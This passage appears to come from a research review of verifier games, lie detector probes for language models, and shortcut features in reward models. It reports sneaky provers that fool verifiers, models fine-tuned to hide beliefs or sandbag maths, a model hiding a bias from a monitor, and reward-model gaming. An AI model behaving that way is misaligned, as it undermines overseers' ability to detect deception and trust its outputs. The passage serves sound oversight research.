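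Another test in the same experiment is better evidence that SRC verifiers learned something about content, because all the solutions came from the helpful prover. Half were correct and half wrong, and the researchers checked whether the one with the highest score was correct. A verifier that recognised only the prover's role would be right half the time. Accuracy rose over the rounds, but the helpful prover also changed between rounds, so part of the gain may come from its mistakes becoming easier to see. Kirchner and colleagues report neither this test nor the separate attacks for verifiers trained under CGC, where the results would be more informative about shortcuts.

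The game also failed with some verifier sizes. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. In one sample, the prover opens with several sentences about "useful notations" and then answers a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that the smallest verifier can't check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They say poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause.

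### Did the tell cause the failure under CGC?

Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that under CGC the two provers quickly settle into distinct styles, which leave obvious clues that don't help the verifier learn what makes a solution correct. This is consistent with the earlier account of gradient starvation, in which a tell that fits nearly every example leaves little error to learn the content from. They found that a tell was available but did not measure whether the verifier used it.

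Tuning might also explain part of the difference. The researchers chose the share of older solutions in the mixture by trying different values under SRC, then reused that share for CGC. They note that CGC may have needed other settings or more rounds.

A verifier too weak to check solutions would also show no gain in robustness, whether or not the provers had distinct styles. But weakness alone can't explain why the rewards gave different results, since a verifier of the same size did improve under SRC. Weakness could still contribute if CGC led to errors that were harder for that verifier to detect.

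The more serious rival explanation is that the sneaky solutions under CGC were too poor to teach the verifier much. A verifier trained on crude errors can learn a real content rule, such as rejecting nonsense, and still miss a single wrong step. Crude solutions would also be easy to separate from good ones, so the AUC would be just as high under this explanation. Under SRC, the errors became more localised over the rounds. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests mostly sound solutions with one bad passage. Such solutions seem more useful for learning to check steps. However, each CGC round continued until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, so they can't have been too crude to fool at least that round's verifier.

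The same researchers also trained provers without roles, which they call iterative Goodharting. They rewarded one prover with the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent, then trained the next verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that prover. Without roles, no role-specific tell could predict whether a solution was correct. These verifiers generally became harder to fool with the same kind of training, but only sometimes became more robust against attackers trained with the SRC or CGC reward. Removing the roles also changed the kinds of errors in the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tell.

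For a cleaner experiment, researchers could have another model rewrite all the solutions from a CGC run in one style, keeping every step and error. If a small classifier could no longer tell whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky prover, they could train one verifier on the originals and an identical one on the rewritten versions, then test both on subtle errors. They could also test the first verifier on solutions with the styles swapped, so that correct solutions look sneaky and wrong ones look helpful.

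| Explanation | Verdicts when the styles are swapped | Effect of removing the tell from training |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier learned a shortcut | Follow the style | It starts to catch subtle errors |
| The verifier is too weak to check | Follow the style | Its accuracy falls to near chance |
| The errors were too crude | Follow the content when errors are crude | It still catches only crude errors |

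The swap alone wouldn't show whether a verifier relies on style because it learned a shortcut or because it can't check the content. The retraining test separates these two cases, but only if the rewriting model doesn't correct the errors, which the researchers would need to check by hand on a sample.

### Why the equilibrium theorems leave the question open

Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and proved that it has the right solution under certain conditions. In their version, the verifier decides whether the answer to a question is yes, and the prover always argues for yes. The result depends on who moves first.

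If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If the two choose simultaneously, they can get stuck where the verifier ignores the prover and neither can gain by changing alone. The game works well when the verifier commits first, before seeing the particular question and on the assumption that the prover will respond as well as it can. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. Anil and colleagues proved that the players are in such an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound.

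Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for helpful and sneaky provers. At equilibrium, the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives. It also can't give a positive score to a wrong solution that the sneaky prover isn't using, because the prover could earn more by switching to that solution, which would break the equilibrium.

The argument rules out a verifier that relies on greetings at equilibrium, because the sneaky prover would gain by copying the helpful prover's greeting. But the theorem only describes the equilibrium, and the verifier can rely on one superficial cue after another during the training that leads there.

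Actual training also differs from the game in the theorem. The leading verifier in the theorem accounts for every reply a prover could make, but the trained verifier is fitted to solutions that earlier provers wrote. The worked example with two roles showed that the best predictor against those fixed provers uses the tell. The theorem also assumes that provers can produce any solution and always find the best one. Real provers train for a limited number of steps, and if the sneaky prover never learns to drop a habit, the training data contains no evidence that the habit is unreliable.

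The SRC reward worked better than CGC in training, even though it breaks the theorem's assumption that every solution suited to the role earns more than every solution that isn't. CGC essentially satisfies this assumption, but SRC gives −1 to any solution with a below-average score.

Anil and colleagues warned that high accuracy during training could mean that the verifier was detecting the prover's "tell" instead of checking the proof. To test for this, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover against it or directly optimised the prover's messages to make the verifier accept. In one of their two toy tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. It could see only part of the image, but the prover could tell it where to look.

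On that task, a verifier trained in the game had a precision of 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages, so nearly everything it accepted was a true yes. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero in both tests. Adversarial training can therefore produce a verifier that checks the content, at least when it only has to look for a plus sign at a given spot. Finding the missing addition in a written solution is much harder. These tests also show only that a fixed verifier resists the search method used, so it may still accept incorrect proofs that are hard to find.

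Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem by Anil and colleagues depends on restricting the strategies the players can use. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium may not correspond to a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not correspond to an equilibrium. They restored the correspondence with a protocol in which prover and verifier exchange several messages and the players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average.

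That change matters because a verifier that relies on a tell that fits 99 percent of cases has a low average loss, even though it is wrong on every exception. A worst-case loss would expose those errors, but it is much harder to minimise. In their main language-model experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers for eight rounds to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. The faulty programs contained a small planted bug, with a median of seven edits. The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. Most protocols also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. That number is closer to a worst-case measure than average accuracy is, but it doesn't identify which features the verifier used.

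### The decoupled game

In the ordinary game, the helpful prover must both find the right answer and explain it in a way the verifier can check, which lowers accuracy. Kim and Lee, whose game supplied the library example, use separate models for these two tasks. They first train a solver for accuracy alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, then plays the faithful and sneaky roles.

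The sneaky translator gets the problem, the solver's work and the true answer. Because it knows the true answer, it can avoid giving it without having to solve the problem. Its prompt lets it either follow the solver's reasoning or invent a flawed solution. Its reward resembles SRC. It gets −2 for a correct answer and also −2 for a wrong answer with a below-average score, so crude errors bring no advantage.

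The translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time on test problems, so hardly any accuracy was lost:

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

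The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee report no measure of separability and no test with human readers.

The two roles have quite different prompts, and only one prompt includes the true answer, so the roles may write in different styles from the start. But the faithful translator keeps the solver's mistakes, so style would predict the label only imperfectly.

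A separability curve would also help interpret their reproduction of the ordinary game. They stopped it in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. By then, the verifier may have learned to check the sums, or it may have recognised a habit that the sneaky prover couldn't lose because its training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

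### Separability in other co-trained judges

The curves from Kirchner and colleagues appear to be the only published measurements of how well the roles can be told apart while a verifier is trained on correctness labels. Similar later studies use other labels or designs.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a verifier of single reasoning steps together with a generator of deceptive ones. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches and −1 for a correct step. A wrong step therefore earns more than a correct one even when the verifier catches it, as in CGC. If this reward ordering makes the roles diverge in CGC, this game may have the same problem. Some surface features could also influence the correctness labels directly, because the labels come from an automatic comparison with a reference solution,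 based on measures such as text similarity and matching nouns and numbers.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a critic trained to accept all expert text and reject all text from the model being trained learns to distinguish styles instead of the quality of reasoning. To prevent this, the method adds the model's own text to the critic's positive examples and corrupted expert text to the negative ones.

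In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a classifier on responses labelled by author. It uses eight features of a response, including length, topic and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, to separate demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from responses by another model. On new examples, its AUC was 0.833 for responses addressed to adults and 0.910 for those addressed to children. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 responses by one model, its choice beat a random alternative in only 54.1 and 62.7 percent, respectively, of the comparisons that weren't ties. The classifier was thus much better at telling two authors apart than at ranking one author's responses. The researchers think this is partly because the 16 responses were similar. The comparisons also measured the overall quality of the responses rather than whether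 they were true.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) describes a critic whose good test score was misleading. Wang trained the critic to distinguish a model family's real reasoning from imitations, so that a generator could learn from its verdicts. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it "fitted shortcuts" within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing useful to learn. Wang's solution was to make the critic at least as large as the generator. In the OpenAI game, however, much smaller verifiers improved and one as large as the prover didn't, so the right size probably depends on the task. Wang gives no figures for the failed critic, which was trained to judge whether reasoning was genuine, not whether it was correct.

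## Whether a detector trained on one kind of lie recognises another

The new attackers in the OpenAI experiment were too similar to the old provers to show whether a judge fails against a deceiver with unfamiliar habits. Researchers have run a similar test on lie detectors for language models, using lies that differ more. They train a detector on one kind of lie, such as lies a model is instructed to tell, and test it on another, such as lies it tells without being asked. Most of these detectors are probes, which read a model's internal activations, so they are only partly comparable to a judge that reads text.

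### What a failed transfer can mean

A detector may miss new lies because its threshold is wrong. A probe gives each answer a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old lies score about 0.9 and truthful answers about 0.1, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If the new lies score about 0.4 and truthful answers still score about 0.1, the detector catches none of the new lies. But it still ranks every lie above every truthful answer, so its AUC is still 1, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would let it catch them.

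A detector may fail on a new kind of lie because those lies are harder to detect by any method. To check this, researchers can train a fresh detector on the new lies. If it also fails, the activations may not contain a usable signal. If it succeeds, the old detector had learned something specific to the old lies.

| Cause of the failure | Does the old detector still rank the new lies above truthful answers? | Does a detector trained on the new lies work? |
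|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Harder lies | No | No |
| Shortcut | No | Yes |

Even the pattern in the last row doesn't prove that the detector learned a tell. A detector that looks for statements contradicting the known facts does check content, but it will miss an answer that misleads only by leaving something out. The fresh detector may also have succeeded by learning a new shortcut.

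### Paid reviewers and real ones

Researchers studying fake hotel reviews ran into this problem long before language models. In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid crowd workers to write 400 fake positive reviews of Chicago hotels and collected 400 apparently genuine ones from TripAdvisor. A classifier using the reviews' wording told them apart with about 90 percent accuracy. In 2013, Mukherjee and colleagues tried similar classifiers on reviews that Yelp had published or filtered out as suspicious, and got about 68 percent accuracy.

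Mukherjee and colleagues trained their classifiers on Yelp's reviews, so cues carried over from older data can't explain the low score. Either fake reviews posted on Yelp are harder to recognise by their wording, or some of the labels were wrong, since a filtered review isn't necessarily fake. The 90 percent figure may therefore reflect how crowd workers write on assignment more than how fake reviews are written in general. Similarly, the telltale wording in the inference datasets came from people writing to order.

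### Lies on instruction and lies unasked

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method in which a lie detector picks out the answers that need expensive checking. Its main dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, at least one of them sensitive, and a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, new irrigation units have raised a farm's efficiency by 10 percent, and the deceptive answer puts the increase at almost 50 percent.

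For some experiments, the researchers had Llama models write the answers. To get lies, they usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response". GPT-4o mini then labelled each answer as truthful, deceptive or ambiguous. The models also gave some deceptive answers without being told to, which the researchers call spontaneous.

The detector was a logistic regression on activations from the model's middle layer, taken at the end of the answer. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but did little better than chance on most tests with spontaneous lies.

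| Measure | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on all lies together | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on DolusChat's original answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The paired AUC is the probability that a lie scores above the truthful answer to the same prompt. It corrects for the possibility that models lie spontaneously only in unusual scenarios. For instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00.

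The overall AUC hides the problem because spontaneous lies were rare. They made up 271 of the 2,979 lies in the smaller model's test set and 122 of 2,928 in the larger model's. If a share $s$ of the lies is spontaneous, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = (1-s)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{instructed}} + s\,\text{AUC}_{\text{spontaneous}}$$

For the larger model, $s$ is 0.042. A detector that ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous ones at chance would have an overall AUC of 0.979, almost exactly the reported value.

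Instructing a model to deceive seems to change its writing in ways that a detector could learn. Some of the lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues print contain stage directions such as "nervous smile" and "leaning in". The larger model's lies were also shorter, averaging 242 tokens compared with 291 for its truthful answers. One printed answer labelled truthful opens with the stage direction "Jovial, yet cautious tone", and the detector gave it a lie score of 0.796 out of 1. A few examples can't show that the detector relied on stage directions, but removing the directions and measuring the AUC again would help test this.

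The researchers don't treat the missed lies as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because these lies are subtle. They mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one scenario, an intruder has accessed a diplomatic convoy's documents. The truthful answer and the supposedly deceptive one both report the breach, and the detector gave them low scores of 0.21 and 0.10 respectively.

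Some of the missed lies may not be lies, because the only evidence for a spontaneous lie is the labeller's verdict, without an instruction to lie that would support it. Suppose 1,000 uninstructed answers include 100 lies, and the labeller is wrong 10 percent of the time. It will mark 90 real lies and 90 truthful answers as deceptive, so a perfect detector would flag only half of that group. Its paired AUC would still be about 0.75, so labelling errors at that rate couldn't alone explain a value of 0.53.

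The threshold probably matters too, at least for the larger model. One version of its detector had a paired AUC of 0.72, meaning it usually ranked the lie above the truthful answer, yet only 2 percent of spontaneous lies scored high enough to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

### A conflicting result on spontaneous lies

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in another 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. The other set used scenarios that only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 mini sorted the answers into honest and deceptive. Luikham reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers passed, so guessing gets 0.5.

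| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.934 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.893 |

A probe could get the perfect score in the first row by detecting the instruction rather than the lie, because the instruction was part of the prompt and determined the label. The 0.893 in the last row may be inflated, because it is the best result from several combinations of places in the text to train and apply the probe.

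A steering experiment suggests that the two kinds of lie share more than a surface sign that a detector could pick up. Luikham computed the average difference between the model's activations for instructed deception and for honesty, then added it to the activations while the model answered the prompts that didn't tell it to deceive. This raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Subtracting the difference lowered the average omission score from 49.7 to 17.4. The model's representation of instructed deception therefore affects whether it deceives without being told to.

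The finer distinctions didn't transfer. When a probe trained on instructed answers sorted spontaneous ones into honest, fabricated and omitting, it recognised 99.5 percent of honest answers but only 16.4 percent of fabrications and 39.3 percent of omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous answers recognised 92.5 percent of fabrications and 77.1 percent of omissions.

The two studies most likely conflict because their spontaneous lies differ. Luikham wrote scenarios that tempt the model to lie and filtered the answers, which probably left clearer cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues used whatever deceptive answers the model gave without being told to lie. Their comparison is also stricter because it pairs answers to the same prompt. Without pairing, a probe could score well by recognising which scenarios tend to produce lies. But Luikham's results count against that explanation. A probe trained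 and tested at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored only 0.530 on spontaneous lies, so the scenario alone was apparently a weak predictor of whether the model would lie.

Training a new detector on the spontaneous lies from the first study would help explain why the original detector failed on them. If the new detector also failed, the lies would probably be too subtle or badly labelled. If it succeeded, that would mean the original detector had learned something specific to instructed lies.

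### False alarms when the data come from elsewhere

When the developer sets a threshold to catch a fixed share of lies, a poor detector produces more false alarms rather than missing more lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds this way in their main experiments. When the training and test data both came from DolusChat's original answers, the detector falsely flagged under 3 percent of truthful answers while catching 90 percent of lies, for every model with more than a billion parameters.

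They then trained detectors on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples that includes prompts pressuring a model to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. The detectors for Qwen models flagged more than 30 percent of truthful answers when set to catch 90 percent of lies. The detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged about 50 percent of truthful answers when set to catch 99 percent of lies. When its training data matched the test data, the Llama detector flagged only 10.3 percent of truthful answers while catching every lie.

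Changing the author had a similar effect even when the scenarios stayed the same. People or other language models wrote DolusChat's original answers, which are short. A detector trained on those answers falsely flagged more than half of the smaller Llama's truthful answers at high detection rates. The lies changed along with the truthful answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate style, but a detector that had learned the original authors' habits would fail in this way.

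### Lies that training put there

A model can also lie because its training taught it to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared these lies with prompted ones. For the prompted lies, they had models answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For the trained-in lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, producing 13 models in all. One kind assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English.

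Training a model to say something false might change what it believes, in which case it wouldn't be lying. The researchers therefore kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, if a model thinks the user is female, it should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. In tests like this, the older Qwen model acted on its trained belief about gender in 60 percent of cases, and the newer one did so in 78 percent.

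Three of the detectors use activations or output probabilities. The Apollo probe is trained on facts that a model completes under honest and deceptive prompts. The Did-You-Lie probe uses activations recorded while the model answers whether it just lied. For the third detector, the model is given 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer, and the detector checks the probabilities of the model's replies for a pattern.

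| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained each detector separately for every model, using prompted lies, so the drop can't come from applying a detector to an unfamiliar model. The threshold explains part of the drop. With an AUC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still ranked most lies above most truthful answers, but at its chosen threshold it did hardly better than guessing. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, though, so the threshold can't explain the fall in AUC from 0.91 to 0.75.

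To find out what caused the rest, Cooney and colleagues took models that hadn't been fine-tuned and gave them the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they apparently fail on this style of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Similar drops in the table therefore seem to have different causes.

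A wrong threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose method the Apollo probe follows, reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

### Lies that a detector ranks backwards

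Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used a fresh detector to check whether new lies were simply harder. They trained probes on DolusChat and tested them on four sets of lies from another benchmark, Liars' Bench. One probe read the model's activations over the whole answer. Another read them after a follow-up exchange that asks whether the last response was deceptive and fills in the answer "No". The fresh detector read the same follow-up exchange but learned from half of the test set. These are the AUCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two thirds of the way through its layers:

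| Kind of lie | Trained on DolusChat, reads the answer | Trained on DolusChat, reads the follow-up | Trained on the same kind of lie, reads the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About what the model itself is | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choice on a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last two columns differ only in the training data, and the gap between them is large. The activations therefore contained a signal, but the probes trained on DolusChat had learned a different one.

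On the last kind of lie, these probes did far worse than chance. An AUC of 0.13 means that they rated the truthful answer as more deceptive than the lie 87 percent of the time, so reversing every verdict would have made a fairly good detector. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways, but a probe that relied on tone could also produce this result. In DolusChat, the truthful answer usually admits bad news and the lie reassures. When a model denies hazardous knowledge, the lie is the negative answer. A probe that had learned to rate negative answers as truthful would rank these lies backwards, just as a judge that relies on greetings fails when the deceiver adopts the honest side's greeting. Nobody has tested this explanation on these probes, and the reversal was much weaker in a second model, Gemma-2-27B, where a comparable probe had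 an AUC of 0.35.

The studies also give mixed evidence on whether training on more varied lies helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend diverse training data that represent the intended use. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found that the best choice depended on the test set and the layer. A probe trained on all three together was never the best. This comparison is tentative, since it covers two layers of one model and includes no significance tests. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Training data that matched the test clearly helped in the first study, but matching the test isn't the same as adding variety.

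### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these tests need correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A single transcript rarely shows whether a model is doing this.

One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter could test whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers can similarly vary what a model believes about its audience and observe whether its answers change.

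A loan-application experiment shows the same ambiguity in a language model. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The monitor failed to detect this bias, but the model may have only learned to describe some people harshly, without aiming to conceal anything.

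A model that follows an instruction to lie may be playing a role, with no intention of misleading anyone. The instruction can also change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. A detector trained on instructed lies may therefore have learned to recognise role-play. If it misses strategic deception, that may be because role-play and strategic deception have little in common inside the model.

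Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including labelling statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, and reading its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues use both. They find limited evidence that seven earlier families of models trained to deceive held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. But they acknowledge that their own check is circular, because confirming that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

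A judge of mathematical solutions avoids most of this difficulty, because its labels record only whether the answer is correct.

### How far a probe resembles a judge

A probe can use information that the text doesn't contain. When a model says it has no information about the user's gender, the sentence reads the same whether it is true or false. Only the model's activations or its reasoning could reveal the difference. A judge that sees only the answer can't detect such a lie, so its failure wouldn't be evidence for or against shortcut learning.

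The detector built by Hollinsworth and colleagues resembles a judge in two ways. First, it had no access to the internal state of whoever wrote the lie. In the main experiments, people or other models had written the training answers, and the detector used the activations of an unmodified Llama or Qwen model as it processed the finished text. Second, like a standard reward model, it computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation. The main difference is that training a judge usually changes the representation as well as the weights. The judge can then learn to check content in a way the detector couldn't, but it can also become more sensitive to a deceiver's habits. How badly such a detector fails is therefore a poor guide to how badly a judge will fail.

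In the study by Cooney and colleagues, a judge that reads text did best on trained-in lies. They prompted GPT-5.5 Pro to read each model's reasoning along with its answer, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But they had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed, which favours a judge that can read the reasoning. They also hadn't trained this judge on labelled lies, so it couldn't have learned one deceiver's habits from them.

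Hollinsworth and colleagues trained reward models to judge text. After they trained the smallest Qwen model against one of these, nearly all of its answers began with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you". Many of the answers were truthful, and the researchers suggest that the model had found a style that earned high rewards whatever the content. An honest answer in DolusChat might also begin this way, since honesty there usually means admitting bad news.

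## Which surface features judges respond to, and how this is tested

The spread of "Unfortunately" through one model's answers suggests that its reward model scored that opening highly, but training can also spread a phrase that merely appears alongside whatever is rewarded. The direct test is to change only the phrase and have the judge score the answer again, though many published findings about judges rest on weaker evidence.

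### Two answers that differ only in hedging

Here are two correct answers to the library problem:

- Today's figure is 3 × 42 = 126, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168.
- Today's figure is probably 3 × 42 = 126, so I think the total is 42 + 126 = 168.

If two answers contain the same calculation and only one contains hedging, a judge of correctness should give them the same score. A developer who suspects that hedging lowers the score could start by checking how common it is among correct and wrong answers in the training data. In an invented example, 100 of 500 correct answers contain hedging, compared with 300 of 500 wrong ones.

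| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong | Average score from a perfect content checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 100 | 300 | 75% | −0.50 |
| Plain | 400 | 200 | 33% | +0.33 |

Hedging predicts the label here, so a judge could learn to use it. The counts don't show that any judge does.

The developer could then check whether the judge gives hedged answers lower scores. This is better evidence because it concerns the judge itself, but it can mislead. The last column of the table shows results for a judge that ignores hedging, checks every sum perfectly, and gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. It still scores hedged answers 0.83 lower on average than plain ones, because more of them are wrong. Comparing hedged and plain answers only among correct answers would remove this gap, but the hedged ones might still be longer or deal with harder problems.

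The strongest evidence comes from editing an answer and seeing how its score changes. For example, the developer can have the judge score both of the answers above. If the plain answer gets 1.0 and the hedged one 0.4, the edit lowered the score by 0.6 points. The edit also added three words, and the extra length could explain some of the drop, so the developer should also score a version with three neutral words added and repeat the comparison on many answers.

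Whether 0.6 is a large effect depends on how far apart the judge usually scores correct and wrong answers. If the gap is 2, a hedged correct answer still scores higher than a plain wrong one, but if the gap is 0.5, it scores lower.

An editing test shows that a judge responds to hedging, but not what caused it to do so. To show that the judge learned this from a particular deceiver, researchers would need to compare the judge before and after training on that deceiver's answers, or train two copies of the judge, one on data with the hedging and one on data without it.

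### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

All these tests require someone to think of hedging first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated method that also proposes which features to test. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than three bullet points. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the programs match their descriptions.

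The method then runs the programs on labelled data. It keeps a pattern if the pattern's association with a label is statistically significant after correcting for the number of patterns tested, and if the association also appears in a separate part of the data. On 5,000 examples from the inference dataset MultiNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and word overlap between the two sentences.

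To find out whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, the researchers first check whether it gives the pattern's usual label too often on counterexamples, where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and Qwen3-32B checks the label without seeing the original one. The pattern counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the usual label, by more than three percentage points on average.

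BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The pattern most strongly associated with its label in the data had no confirmed effect on either model, although that test had only 27 pairs. On film reviews, words like "terrible" predicted the label well. But when the rewriting kept the review's sentiment, none of the 13 word patterns with enough examples to test significantly affected BERT's predictions. A strong association in the data therefore does not by itself show that a model depends on the pattern.

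A human reviewer found that 6 of 100 accepted rewrites did not keep the correct label. Many rewrites also removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any single pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery part of the method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark marks answers as chosen or rejected, and a reward model should score the chosen ones higher. The last column of the table below is calculated from the odds ratios they report. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

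| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label | Odds ratio | Share with that label, pattern present | Share with that label, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% | 70% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
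| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Safety | Words of apology | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |

The task in RewardBench 2 is generally to pick the best of four answers, so about 75 percent of answers are rejected whatever they look like. The 82 percent rejection rate for long answers is therefore only about 7 points higher than usual. Answers with headers are chosen 47 percent of the time, almost twice the usual 25 percent.

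This analysis included no reward models, so it shows which shortcuts were available but not which ones any judge used. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, so a reward model trained on other data can't learn these patterns from it. However, the model's score will be misleading if its existing habits match them.

Some of these patterns may not be shortcuts. When refusing a dangerous request is the right response, an apology is a normal part of it, just as "terrible" is a normal part of a bad review. The opening phrase in the mathematics subset is more likely to be a shortcut, because an offer of help doesn't indicate whether the solution is right.

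### Length

A deceiver's answers can stand out by being either shorter or longer than honest ones. The wrong answer to the library problem is shorter because it leaves out a step, while a deceiver that adds false justifications would write more.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the answers people choose in human preference data tend to be the longer ones. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80 percent of the winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens. It also proves that ordinary reward-model training can't always distinguish cases where length itself influences the preference from cases where length only accompanies what people prefer.

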